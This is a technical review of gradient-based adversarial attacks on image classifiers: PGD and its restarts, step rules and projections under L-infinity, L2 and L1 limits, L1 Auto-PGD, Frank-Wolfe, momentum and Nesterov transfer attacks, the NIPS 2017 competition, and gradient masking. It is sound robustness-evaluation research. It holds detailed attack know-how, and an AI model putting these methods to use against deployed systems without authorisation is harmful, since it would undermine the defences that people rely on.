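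In 2017 and in the conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that they trained with their "optimal" first-order adversary, but in a later revision they called PGD a "reliable" one. Others stated the claim without qualification. Liu and Tsang write that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary", although their own gradient attack did better. On the network from the MNIST challenge, with 200 steps and 50 restarts for each attack, their attack reduced accuracy to 88.35%, while PGD reduced it to 89.49%. Mądry and colleagues did not define "significantly", so it is unclear whether a gap of about one percentage point contradicts their conjecture.

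### What the experiments leave open

Ten images are a small sample for a claim about all inputs. If one CIFAR-10 image in ten had widely scattered peaks, a random sample of five would miss all such images 59% of the time. The starting points are also few for such a large space. PGD finds a peak only if it starts at a point that leads there. If the points that lead to a particular peak fill one hundred-thousandth of the cube, 100,000 random starts will miss it 37% of the time. They would nearly always miss a peak with a much smaller region. Mądry and colleagues allow for this possibility when they mention isolated maxima.

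The random starting points may also be less varied than they look. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites an argument by Tashiro and colleagues that starting points spread widely through the space of images can still produce nearly identical network outputs, so restarting the attack gives similar results.

A more basic problem is that every run used the same algorithm and the same loss function. Agreement among the runs shows that the starting point has little effect on the final loss PGD reaches, but not that an attack with a different loss function or step rule would reach the same value. If some feature of the network stopped PGD early, it would do so in nearly every run, and the final losses would still be concentrated.

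Runs that reach similar losses can also disagree on whether the network is fooled. Suppose only two classes have appreciable probability. If the true class has 55%, the loss is 0.60 and the prediction is right, but at 45% the loss is 0.80 and the prediction is wrong. These two results would be indistinguishable on the MNIST histograms, where the loss axis runs to 160. The difference hardly matters for a standard network, because PGD usually raises its loss far above the level that guarantees a wrong answer, but it matters a great deal for a robust network, whose losses are much lower.

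The effect of restarts on MNIST accuracy supports this. Under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 91.8% with one run and 89.3% with 20, so on about 250 of the 10,000 test images, whether PGD succeeded depended on where it started. MadryLab found a similar effect on the network from its challenge, where accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 92.52% with a single run to 89.62% with 50 restarts. The final losses may well have looked concentrated in the histograms, but they varied enough between runs that a single run overestimated robust accuracy.

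A small recent study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), modestly supports the same conclusion, though it covers only one dataset and one very small architecture. Durgule trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and recorded the loss at every PGD step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the adversarially trained networks looked alike even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished these networks better.

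Later attacks lowered the 2017 figures only slightly. By August 2021 the lowest accuracy on MadryLab's list for the challenge network was 88.00%, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports 44.03% on the group's public CIFAR-10 network. For these networks and this norm, PGD with enough restarts came fairly close to the best attacks of the next few years.

By contrast, PGD overestimated the same MNIST network's robustness under an L2 limit. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the network still had quite good accuracy at an L2 distance of 4.5, which they interpreted as real robustness. They withdrew this interpretation in a later revision. Perturbations of that size can change what digit an image shows, so a classifier is unlikely to be robust to them, and PGD's failure to find adversarial examples pointed to a problem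 with the attack. A decision-based attack, which uses only the network's predicted classes and no gradients, showed that the network was much less robust.

The likely cause was a thresholding step that the network had learned during training. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these rescaled the image and set every value below a threshold to zero. Small changes to a pixel below the threshold do not affect the output, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change it. The decision-based attack is not a first-order method, so its success does not refute the conjecture. But it weakens the security argument that Mądry and colleagues based on the conjecture. They had expected robustness to PGD to give even stronger protection against attackers without access to gradients, yet this attack, which uses no gradients, did better than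 PGD.

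## Why the step is a sign: steepest ascent under L-infinity, L2 and L1 limits

Mądry and colleagues mostly tested their networks under an L-infinity limit, where each PGD step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. L2 and L1 limits require differently shaped steps and different projections. Under an L1 limit, early versions of PGD were so weak that several networks looked more robust than they were.

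### The steepest step under each norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image and v a step of length at most α in the chosen norm. To first order, the step raises the loss by gᵀv, and the attacker wants the v that maximizes this. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes PGD this way and calls it projected steepest descent. That name is more exact than "projected gradient descent" because the best step is parallel to the gradient only under the L2 norm.

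The largest possible gain is α times the dual norm of g, which is a different norm for each type of limit. Under L-infinity, the best step is α·sign(g), as in FGSM, and the gain is α times the L1 norm of g. Under L2, gᵀv equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between g and v. It is largest when v points along g, so L2 is its own dual. Under L1,

gᵀv ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ||vᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ |gᵢ| · Σᵢ |vᵢ| ≤ α · maxᵢ |gᵢ|

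and the attacker reaches this bound by spending the whole budget on the entry with the largest derivative. The dual norm of L1 is therefore L-infinity.

For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and α = 1, the steps are:

| Limit | Rule | Step | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | α · sign(g) | (1, −1, 1) | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| L2 | α · g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | √10.25 ≈ 3.20 |
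| L1 | α · sign(gᵢ) on the largest entry only | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |

These gains can't be used to rank the norms, because a budget of 1 allows different changes under each. The L-infinity step in the table has an L1 length of 3, so it gains only 1.5 per unit of L1 length, half as much as the one-entry step. The longest step parallel to the gradient that fits an L-infinity limit of 1 is (1, −0.33, 0.17). It gains 3.42 instead of 4.5, because it leaves most of the change allowed in the second and third entries unused.

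### Projections and the pixel limits

A step can carry the perturbation out of the ball. Projection then replaces it with the nearest perturbation inside, where "nearest" refers to Euclidean distance whatever the norm of the ball. For the perturbation (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), the projections are:

| Limit | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.3 | Clip each entry to between −ε and ε | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) |
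| L2, ε = 0.5 | Multiply by ε / ‖δ‖₂ if δ is too long | (0.47, −0.16, 0.08) |
| L1, ε = 0.6 | Soft-threshold | (0.5, −0.1, 0) |

Soft-thresholding moves every entry towards zero by the same amount η, and entries smaller than η become zero. Maini and colleagues give the standard way to find η. Sort the magnitudes from largest to smallest, γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ …, and let ρ be the largest j for which

γⱼ − (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε) / j > 0

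Then η = (γ₁ + … + γ_ρ − ε) / ρ. In the example the condition holds for j = 1 and j = 2 but not for j = 3, so ρ = 2 and η = (0.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.1.

Under L-infinity, clipping can also keep the pixel values between 0 and 1, and the projection stays exact. Exact projection is harder under L2 and L1, because the limit applies to all the entries together. Early L1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped the pixels, which always gives a valid image but not always the nearest one. Croce and Hein (2021) show in *Mind the Box* that this shortcut weakens L1 attacks.

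Suppose, in the L1 example, that the first pixel value is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5. The first can rise by only 0.2, so clipping turns (0.5, −0.1, 0) into (0.2, −0.1, 0), which uses half of the 0.6 budget. The exact projection is (0.2, −0.2, 0.1), with an L1 length of 0.5. The shortcut uses less of the budget because it shrinks the second and third entries to leave room for a change of 0.5 in the first, which clipping then reduces to 0.2.

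Croce and Hein prove that the shortcut never gives a point farther from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection, and gives a strictly closer one under mild conditions. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore has difficulty reaching parts of the allowed set. In their simulations of steps that changed fewer than 50 entries, the shortcut gave points deep inside the ball, while the exact projection gave points on its surface. The exact projection needs little more than a sort, so it takes about as long as the ordinary L1 projection.

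Rescaling and then clipping is also inexact under L2, but the pixel limits matter most under L1, where the usual ε is much larger. On CIFAR-10, ε is commonly 12 for L1 and 0.5 for L2. An L1 perturbation of size 12 can change twelve entries from 0 to 1, or nearly all 3,072 entries by one brightness step.

### Early L1 attacks

The steepest L1 step changes only one entry, so an attack needs many steps to reach the L1 limit ε. With steps of length 1 and ε = 12, it needs at least twelve, and more when pixels reach 0 or 1 early. The attack can also get stuck if the entry with the largest derivative is already at 0 or 1 and the step pushes it out of range. Clipping then undoes the step, and the next step may push the same entry again.

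*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) presents sparse L1 descent, an attack that changes many entries at once. It keeps only the gradient entries with magnitudes at or above a chosen percentile and replaces them with their signs. It then scales the result to a fixed L1 length and projects it onto the L1 ball. At the 99th percentile, a step on a CIFAR-10 image changes 31 entries.

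Maini and colleagues instead drew the number of entries at random from 5 to 20 and divided the step length equally among them. They found that varying the number helped against gradient masking. Their attack also skips entries that cannot move any further in the direction of the gradient.

Multi steepest descent uses this step to train networks against all three norms at once. At each iteration, it computes the L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps from the current perturbation, projects each result onto the ball for its norm, and continues from the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively, a network trained this way had an accuracy of 47.0% against the strongest attack found for each image under any of the three limits. A network trained on the examples from three separate PGD attacks reached 40.6%.

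A CIFAR-10 network trained only against L1 PGD had an accuracy of 69.1% under that attack, but only 7.9% when Maini and colleagues counted the best of all their L1 attacks. The pointwise attack, which uses the network's decisions and no gradients, alone reduced accuracy to 8.4%. Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar problem on MNIST. Their network trained on gradient attacks under all three norms seemed robust to L1 and L2 perturbations, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. They concluded that adversarial training can produce gradient masking even with strong first-order attacks.

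### L1 Auto-PGD

To design a stronger L1 attack, Croce and Hein first derived the steepest step that respects both the L1 budget and the pixel limits. The step moves the entry with the largest absolute derivative to 0 or 1, then does the same with the next largest, and continues until the budget is used up. With the gradient (3, −1, 0.5), pixel values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.6, it raises the first entry by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.4, for a predicted gain of 1.0. Using the whole budget on the first entry would give a predicted gain of 1.8, but clipping the pixel to 1 reduces this to 0.6.

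The number of entries in this step depends on the image. If pixel values are uniformly random, an entry can move by half the brightness range on average, so about 25 entries use up a budget of 12. This partly justifies the multi-entry steps of the earlier attacks, which their designers had chosen for speed. Croce and Hein found that sparse L1 descent worked best on average when it changed 1% of the entries per step, but the best setting varied between networks.

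Their own attack, L1 Auto-PGD, adjusts the number as it runs. It adapts Auto-PGD, a 2020 version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, to the L1 norm:

1. Start with steps that change a fifth of all entries (about 614 on CIFAR-10) and have an L1 length of ε.
2. After each step, project exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the L1 limit and the pixel limits, and keep the image with the highest loss so far.
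3. Each time another 4% of the planned iterations has passed, count the entries changed in the best image so far and divide by 1.5. Later steps change this many entries.
4. If the new number is at least 95% of the previous one, divide the step length by 1.5, but never go below ε/10. Otherwise set the length back to ε and resume from the best image.

Early steps change many entries to explore, and later steps change fewer to refine the result. The number of entries changed per step falls on average to around 2ε by the end, close to the theoretical value, although the rule doesn't require this. Another variant runs the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε and the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, projecting the result onto the next smaller ball each time. This helps because the best points tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which are hard to find directly but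 lie in the interior of the larger balls.

Croce and Hein tested this variant on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 12. The gradient attacks in the table below had 100 iterations each. The Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients, had 5,000 queries.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Sparse L1 descent | L1 Auto-PGD | L1 Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with L1 Auto-PGD | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 71.8% |
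| Trained with multi steepest descent | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 63.5% |
| Trained under an L2 limit (Rice and colleagues, 2020) | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 50.3% |
| Trained under an L-infinity limit (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) | 88.7% | 14.2% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| k-winners-take-all defence | 79.4% | 33.3% | 41.4% | 20.2% |

On the first four networks, changing the step rule and the projection lowered the estimate of robust accuracy by 3.5 to 6.2 percentage points, with the same number of iterations and the same surrogate loss. But on the k-winners-take-all defence, which is known to mask gradients, the older attack did better than L1 Auto-PGD, and the gradient-free search did much better than both.

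Published L1 accuracies had also been too high. A fixed ensemble of L1 Auto-PGD and two other attacks reduced the accuracies of two networks from Maini and colleagues from the reported 53.0% and 54.0% to 46.5% and 46.8%. The accuracies of two networks trained by other groups fell from the reported 81.2% and 59.6% to 15.1% and 7.6%.

L1 Auto-PGD also made L1 adversarial training work. When Croce and Hein trained a network against ten steps of sparse L1 descent, it stayed robust to that attack, but after about 4,000 training iterations its accuracy under L1 Auto-PGD dropped close to zero. Training against ten steps of L1 Auto-PGD avoided this collapse, and the resulting network kept about 60% accuracy under the strongest attacks, roughly eight points more than the next best network in their comparison. They have no firm explanation for the collapse, but suspect that sparse L1 descent changes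 nearly the same number of entries each time, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind.

### Whether to keep the gradient's magnitudes

Under an L-infinity limit, the sign step moves an entry with a derivative of 3 as far as one with a derivative of 0.5. This is the best single step when the loss is linear and every entry is free to move. In an attack with many steps, neither condition holds for long, because the loss is nonlinear and entries reach their limits, so the magnitudes that the sign step discards might be useful.

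Using the sign has the practical advantage that the step does not depend on the overall size of the gradient. Liu and Tsang report that most gradient entries on MNIST lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, far below the 1/256 that separates neighbouring pixel values. An attack that uses raw gradients has to multiply them by a large factor, and the right factor varies between networks.

Liu and Tsang proposed a compromise called the quantised gradient. They divide g by its largest magnitude, multiply by a whole number b, and round each entry to the nearest integer. Any entry whose magnitude is below 1 before rounding becomes 1 or −1 instead, so that it still moves. With b = 10, the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) becomes (10, −3, 2), and with b = 1 it becomes the sign gradient. They multiply the quantised gradient by the usual step size α, so the entry with the largest derivative moves b times as far as in ordinary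 PGD, unless clipping stops it.

On MadryLab's public CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, quantising the gradient made no useful difference after 100 steps. Accuracy was 45.31% under PGD and 45.32% to 45.57% under the quantised versions. Quantising helped the attack more with few steps and a large ε. At ε = 16/255 and 10 steps, accuracy was 28.98% under PGD and 24.91% under quantised gradients.

The most striking difference was on MNIST, where 20 quantised steps reduced accuracy to 88.89% and 20 sign steps reduced it only to 94.26%. Step length could explain much of this gap. With the step size of 0.01 that Liu and Tsang give for MNIST, 20 sign steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2, but the allowed range, −0.3 to 0.3, is 0.6 wide. From a random start, two-thirds of the pixels cannot reach a given edge of that range. PGD with sign steps matched the 20-step quantised result at about 60 steps, just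 enough to cross the whole range.

The quantised attack that beat PGD by about one percentage point on the MNIST challenge network was a version of the Distributionally Adversarial Attack, which lets the images in a batch influence one another's perturbations. Most of the lead came from that method. It already reached 88.56% with sign gradients, so quantisation accounted for only 0.21 points.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, went further and removed the sign. Simply replacing it with the raw gradient usually weakened PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, seven sign steps reduced accuracy to 43.19%, while seven raw-gradient steps reduced it to 44.54%. The sign steps pushed 86.9% of the perturbation's entries to the edge of the allowed range, but the raw steps pushed only 59.1% there and left many close to zero.

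They also blame the clipping after each step, which erases the magnitudes of earlier gradients. For example, if an entry with a limit of 1, a step size of 1 and successive derivatives of 3, 3 and −1 is clipped after every step, it goes to 1, stays there, and then falls to 0, so one small derivative cancels two large ones. Their method, raw gradient descent, keeps an unclipped running total, which here goes to 3, 6 and then 5. It clips a copy of the total to compute each gradient and to produce the final image, so the entry remains at 1.

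Raw gradient descent reduced the same network's accuracy to 42.88% although it left only 70.6% of the entries at their limits. Moving more entries to their limits therefore does not by itself make an attack stronger. Yang and colleagues use a theorem about small networks to argue that larger changes in the perturbation lead to larger gains in the loss. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it implies that a tiny change cannot increase the loss much without guaranteeing that a large change will.

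In 19 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, all with seven steps and separately tuned step sizes, raw gradient descent lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than signed PGD did. Its advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. Using it for the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps improved the attack by 0 to 0.33 points on 11 networks. It improved transfer between networks more. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, examples made on one network fooled a second, ordinarily trained one 79.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for signed PGD.

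Taking the sign therefore makes little difference to measured robust accuracy once an attack has enough steps. Keeping the gradient magnitudes helps mainly when computation is limited, as in adversarial training, where Yang and colleagues report large gains. A ResNet trained with five raw-gradient steps had a robust accuracy of 44.67%, compared with 29.32% for one trained with five sign steps. They measured both with only 10 steps of PGD, so the true robustness of either network may be lower.

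### Frank-Wolfe attacks

The Frank-Wolfe method avoids projection altogether. At each iteration it finds the perturbation v that would maximise the linearised loss over the entire ball, which is the steepest step from the first table with α = ε. It then moves part of the way towards v:

δ_{k+1} = (1 − γₖ) δₖ + γₖ v

The weight γₖ is between 0 and 1, so the new perturbation lies on the straight line between two points of the ball and cannot leave it. A standard choice is γₖ = 2/(k + 2). If k counts from 0, the first weight is 1, and under an L-infinity limit the first iteration is FGSM. Under L-infinity, the method still discards the magnitudes of the gradient entries, because v is ε·sign(g). Under L1, v changes one entry, so after k iterations the attack has changed at most k entries.

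*A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* introduced the method to this field in 2018 and added momentum, which averages gradients over successive steps. It proves convergence at a rate of 1/√T after T iterations and reports smaller perturbations and faster attacks than its baselines on MNIST and ImageNet. When the loss has many peaks, this rate describes how quickly the search settles but does not guarantee that it reaches the highest peak.

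*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared several Frank-Wolfe variants with PGD under L1 limits. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy, ten Frank-Wolfe steps at ε = 64/255 reduced accuracy to 92.08%, while ten PGD steps reduced it to 94.19%. Variants with momentum or with steps away from earlier choices did no better than the plain method. The Frank-Wolfe perturbations changed fewer than three entries on average.

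This is weak evidence for replacing PGD. The limit is about 1/48 of the usual 12, and neither attack did much damage. The PGD baseline also changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 entries, by less than 1/40 of a brightness step on average, so it cannot have used the sparse steps that make PGD effective under L1. Korotkova and Katrutsa did not compare their attacks with sparse L1 descent or L1 Auto-PGD.

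The results for a vision transformer are harder to interpret. The accuracies for ten plain Frank-Wolfe steps are identical to those for the first network at all four limits, which suggests a copying error. After five steps at the largest limit, the transformer's accuracy was 97.21%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 97.28%. Ten Frank-Wolfe steps took about a hundredth of the time of ten PGD steps on the first network, but the two methods took similar times on the transformer.

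## Momentum and Nesterov steps, 2017 to 2019

BIM and PGD choose each step from the current gradient alone. In 2017 Dong and colleagues added momentum, which also takes earlier gradients into account, because BIM's adversarial examples transferred poorly to other networks. Momentum roughly doubled the success rate on networks the attacker had not seen. It made much less difference to white-box attacks, the kind used to measure robust accuracy.

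### The momentum iterative method

The momentum iterative method, or MI-FGSM, starts at the original image with a running sum g₀ = 0 and takes T steps of size α = ε/T:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇ₓL(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1 all gradients so far have equal weight. Under an L2 limit, the attack steps along g_{t+1} itself, scaled to length α.

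BIM's sign step ignores the scale of the gradient, but scale matters in a running sum. Dong and colleagues noticed that it varied between iterations. Cross-entropy makes this likely, because its gradient tends to grow as the network loses confidence in the true class. Without normalisation, the latest gradient could outweigh all the earlier ones, and the attack would behave much like BIM. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that dividing each gradient by its L1 norm makes the sum accumulate directions rather than raw values. Other norms would also work.

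In the following example, ε is 3 brightness levels, and the attack takes three steps of 1 level each with μ = 1. The gradient's first entry changes sign at every step, and the gradients grow quickly.

| Step | Gradient | Normalised gradient | Running sum | Momentum step | BIM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.03, 0.01) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
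| 3 | (6, 4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1.1, 1.4) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

At the second step, the −0.25 in the first entry is too small to cancel the 0.75 already in the sum, so the momentum attack keeps moving in the same direction and ends at (3, 3), a corner of the cube. BIM reverses direction in the first entry at that step and ends at (1, 3). If the momentum attack summed the raw gradients, the second sum would be (−0.97, 3.01), and all three steps would match BIM's. For simplicity, the table gives both attacks the same third gradient, although they would be at different points by then.

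When the gradient's sign alternates between steps, momentum helps if the cause is local irregularities on a longer slope, because it carries the attack past them, but if the attack is stepping back and forth across a peak, momentum carries it further beyond the peak.

### The Nesterov version

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, changed where the attack computes its gradient. Their method, NI-FGSM, first looks ahead in the direction of the running sum:

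x_nes = x_t + α · μ · g_t

It computes the gradient at x_nes, normalises it and adds it to the sum as before, but the step still starts from x_t. Each iteration needs only one gradient, as before, and the first step is the same as in the momentum method because g₀ = 0. The idea is that momentum will carry the attack roughly in the direction of g_t anyway, so a gradient from further along can correct the course earlier. In the example above, the second gradient would come from (1.75, 1.25) instead of (1, 1).

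On a real image, however, the look-ahead in the published formula is tiny. The absolute values of the entries in each normalised gradient add up to 1, so after nine steps with μ = 1, those in the running sum add up to at most 9. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 entries, so with α = 1.6 brightness levels, the look-ahead moves the average entry by at most 0.00005 levels, about 1/30,000 of an ordinary step. Dividing each gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum would make the look-ahead comparable to a step and leave the plain momentum method unchanged. The gains that Lin and colleagues report probably depend on similar scaling in their code.

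### Success on attacked and unseen networks

Dong and colleagues compared momentum (μ = 1) with BIM and FGSM on ImageNet, using ε = 16 brightness levels and ten steps. Lin and colleagues used the same ε and μ on their own sample of 1,000 images. They report 16 steps of 1.6 levels, which does not fit their rule α = ε/T, whereas ten steps would. Both groups made adversarial examples on Inception v3 and then tested them on other networks. The success rates were:

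| Attack | Experiment | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (unseen) | Inception-ResNet v2 (unseen) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Dong and colleagues | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 4.8% |
| BIM | Dong and colleagues | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| Momentum | Dong and colleagues | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| BIM | Lin and colleagues | 99.9% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 2.9% |
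| PGD | Lin and colleagues | 99.5% | 17.3% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| Nesterov | Lin and colleagues | 100.0% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 6.4% |

Momentum more than doubled BIM's success on the two unseen networks with ordinary training. More than 92% of the attacks failed on the adversarially trained network, which had also been trained on adversarial examples made on other networks. Attacks transferred best with μ close to 1. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, BIM's transfer rate gradually declined, while the momentum method's stayed high.

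Lin and colleagues found that the Nesterov version transferred better than momentum when both used the same number of steps, from 4 to 16. Their most striking results came from combining it with other techniques. One of these averages the gradient over five copies of the image, each with pixel values half those of the one before. This raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%, a much larger gain than Nesterov's over momentum. However, it requires computing five gradients per step.

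Later tests confirm the gain from momentum and find only a small difference between standard momentum and Nesterov momentum. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made examples on a ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The average success rate over the benchmark's 12 unseen networks and defences was 21.7% for BIM, 28.7% for FGSM, 33.1% for momentum and 35.0% for Nesterov. On the adversarially trained network in that group, all four attacks scored between 39.7% and 40.8%.

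Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, used a smaller limit of 8/255. With a ResNet-34 as the source, Nesterov beat momentum by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on unseen networks, but it did worse by 0.7 to 2.7 points when they made the examples on three networks at once.

### What momentum adds with full access

Momentum adds almost nothing to the success rate of white-box attacks on ordinary networks. Dong and colleagues attacked four such networks. BIM already fooled them on 98.6% to 100% of images, and adding momentum changed these rates by at most 0.1 percentage points.

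Momentum has more room to improve on BIM when one image has to fool several networks. Tao and colleagues attacked three Inception networks at once, with full access to each. BIM fooled them on 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% of images, and momentum raised these figures to 97.5%, 95.7% and 93.1%. Some of the gain may come from the step rule α = ε/T, which leaves BIM no spare steps to make up for a sign change.

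*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared PGD with and without momentum, at three step sizes, on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Of these six versions, PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy. This suggests that momentum usually helps, though the ranking does not show by how much.

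Momentum did not stop PGD's loss from levelling off too early. In longer runs on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any step size tested. Auto-PGD uses the same momentum term, so its advantage came from how it adjusts its steps.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning, in which teams submitted attacks and defences without seeing one another's programs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran them on 5,000 secret images and set ε at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels for each batch of 100. An attack's score was its success rate over all images and defences.

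Dong and his colleagues, competing as TSAIL, won both attack tracks. Their untargeted attack scored 78.2%, against 77.7% for the runner-up and 34.6% for the best baseline, FGSM. These scores were averages over many defences. Against the defence that resisted it best, TSAIL's attack succeeded on only 13.6% of images, while the runner-up's lowest rate was 34.1%.

The untargeted attack combined momentum with an ensemble, maximising the loss on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. The competition result is as much evidence for ensembles as for momentum, because each improved transfer separately in Dong and colleagues' own experiments. When Inception v3 was the unseen network, BIM examples made on a single other network succeeded on at most 37.8% of images. Adding momentum raised this maximum to 69.8%. An ensemble of three networks without momentum gave 72.1%, and the two together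 gave 87.9%.

In the targeted track, TSAIL scored 40.2% and the runner-up 36.9%. The team had found that targeted examples did not transfer, so it attacked several widely used networks directly. The attack's success probably depended on how many defences were built on those networks. The targeted attack also used a different update. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation and rounded the running sum to whole numbers from −2 to 2 instead of taking the sum's sign.

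Other methods soon improved on the winning attack. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested it against three top defences and three of the competition's baseline networks, and its success rate averaged 66.4%. Randomly resizing and padding the image at each step raised the average to 73.0%.

### Why momentum improves transfer

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum stabilises the direction of the steps, which helps the attack escape poor local maxima, meaning peaks specific to one network. Two networks may have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has small exceptional regions that the other lacks. If BIM gets trapped in such a region, its example fools only the network it was made on.

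As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive steps on Inception v3, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it higher with momentum. But the method nearly guarantees this result. With μ = 1, the tenth running sum contains all nine gradients of the ninth plus one new one, so the two sums will usually point in similar directions whatever the shape of the loss. The measurement confirms that momentum smooths the path, but doesn't establish that a smoother path causes better transfer.

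Dong and colleagues also suggest that steadier steps produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. In the worked example above, the momentum perturbation has an L2 norm of 4.24 and the BIM perturbation 3.16, although both respect the same L-infinity limit. Tao and colleagues found a related difference on real images. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of altered images differs from the originals in a network's features, and got 30.3 for momentum and 11.7 for BIM.

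Size cannot be the whole explanation, so the direction of the perturbation must matter too. FGSM moves practically every entry to its limit and so has about the largest L2 length the cube allows, yet it transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 only 28.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for momentum. Under an L2 limit, the one-step attack used the full allowed length and succeeded on 41.0% of images, while momentum succeeded on 67.6%. Size may still account for part of momentum's advantage over BIM, and testing this would require comparing the two at equal L2 length.

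Recent papers, including Tao and colleagues' and *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), mostly repeat the original explanation that momentum and Nesterov attacks escape poor local optima. Tao and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that attacks that step along a sign may fail to converge even when the loss has a single peak. Their alternative scales each entry by its past momentum and shrinks the steps over time. They prove that it converges if the loss is concave inside the ball, but that assumption is hard to reconcile with the many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found. Their attack transferred from a ResNet-34 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points better than momentum did, but its images also differed more from the originals, so the gain may not come from better convergence.

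Another explanation is that adversarial examples transfer when they lie at flat maxima, where the loss stays high under small changes to the network. Such examples should depend less on the exact decision boundary of one network. Momentum could favour these regions because a running sum of gradients responds slowly to a narrow peak. This explanation is compatible with the one about stable directions, but *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) cautions that the loss must be high as well as flat.

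Stable gradient directions are also a poor indicator of robustness. Durgule found that in ordinary PGD runs, the average loss and the cosine similarity between successive gradients each followed much the same pattern across adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially.

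## Defences that defeated default PGD, and what random restarts revealed, 2018 to 2019

By early 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with PGD or a similar iterative attack. Many defences did well in these tests but lost nearly all their accuracy when other researchers attacked them. The perturbation ball still contained adversarial examples, but PGD had missed them, either because the defence made the gradients useless or because the attack used too few steps and restarts.

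### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, gives each image the class of the most similar training image, so there is no gradient to follow. An attacker can still find its weaknesses with the paper's method, which trains a substitute network on the target model's answers to queries, makes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the target.

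One of the targets was an MNIST network trained on FGSM images at ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded 10.1% of the time with the network's own gradients and 38.5% of the time with the substitute's. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack was failing.

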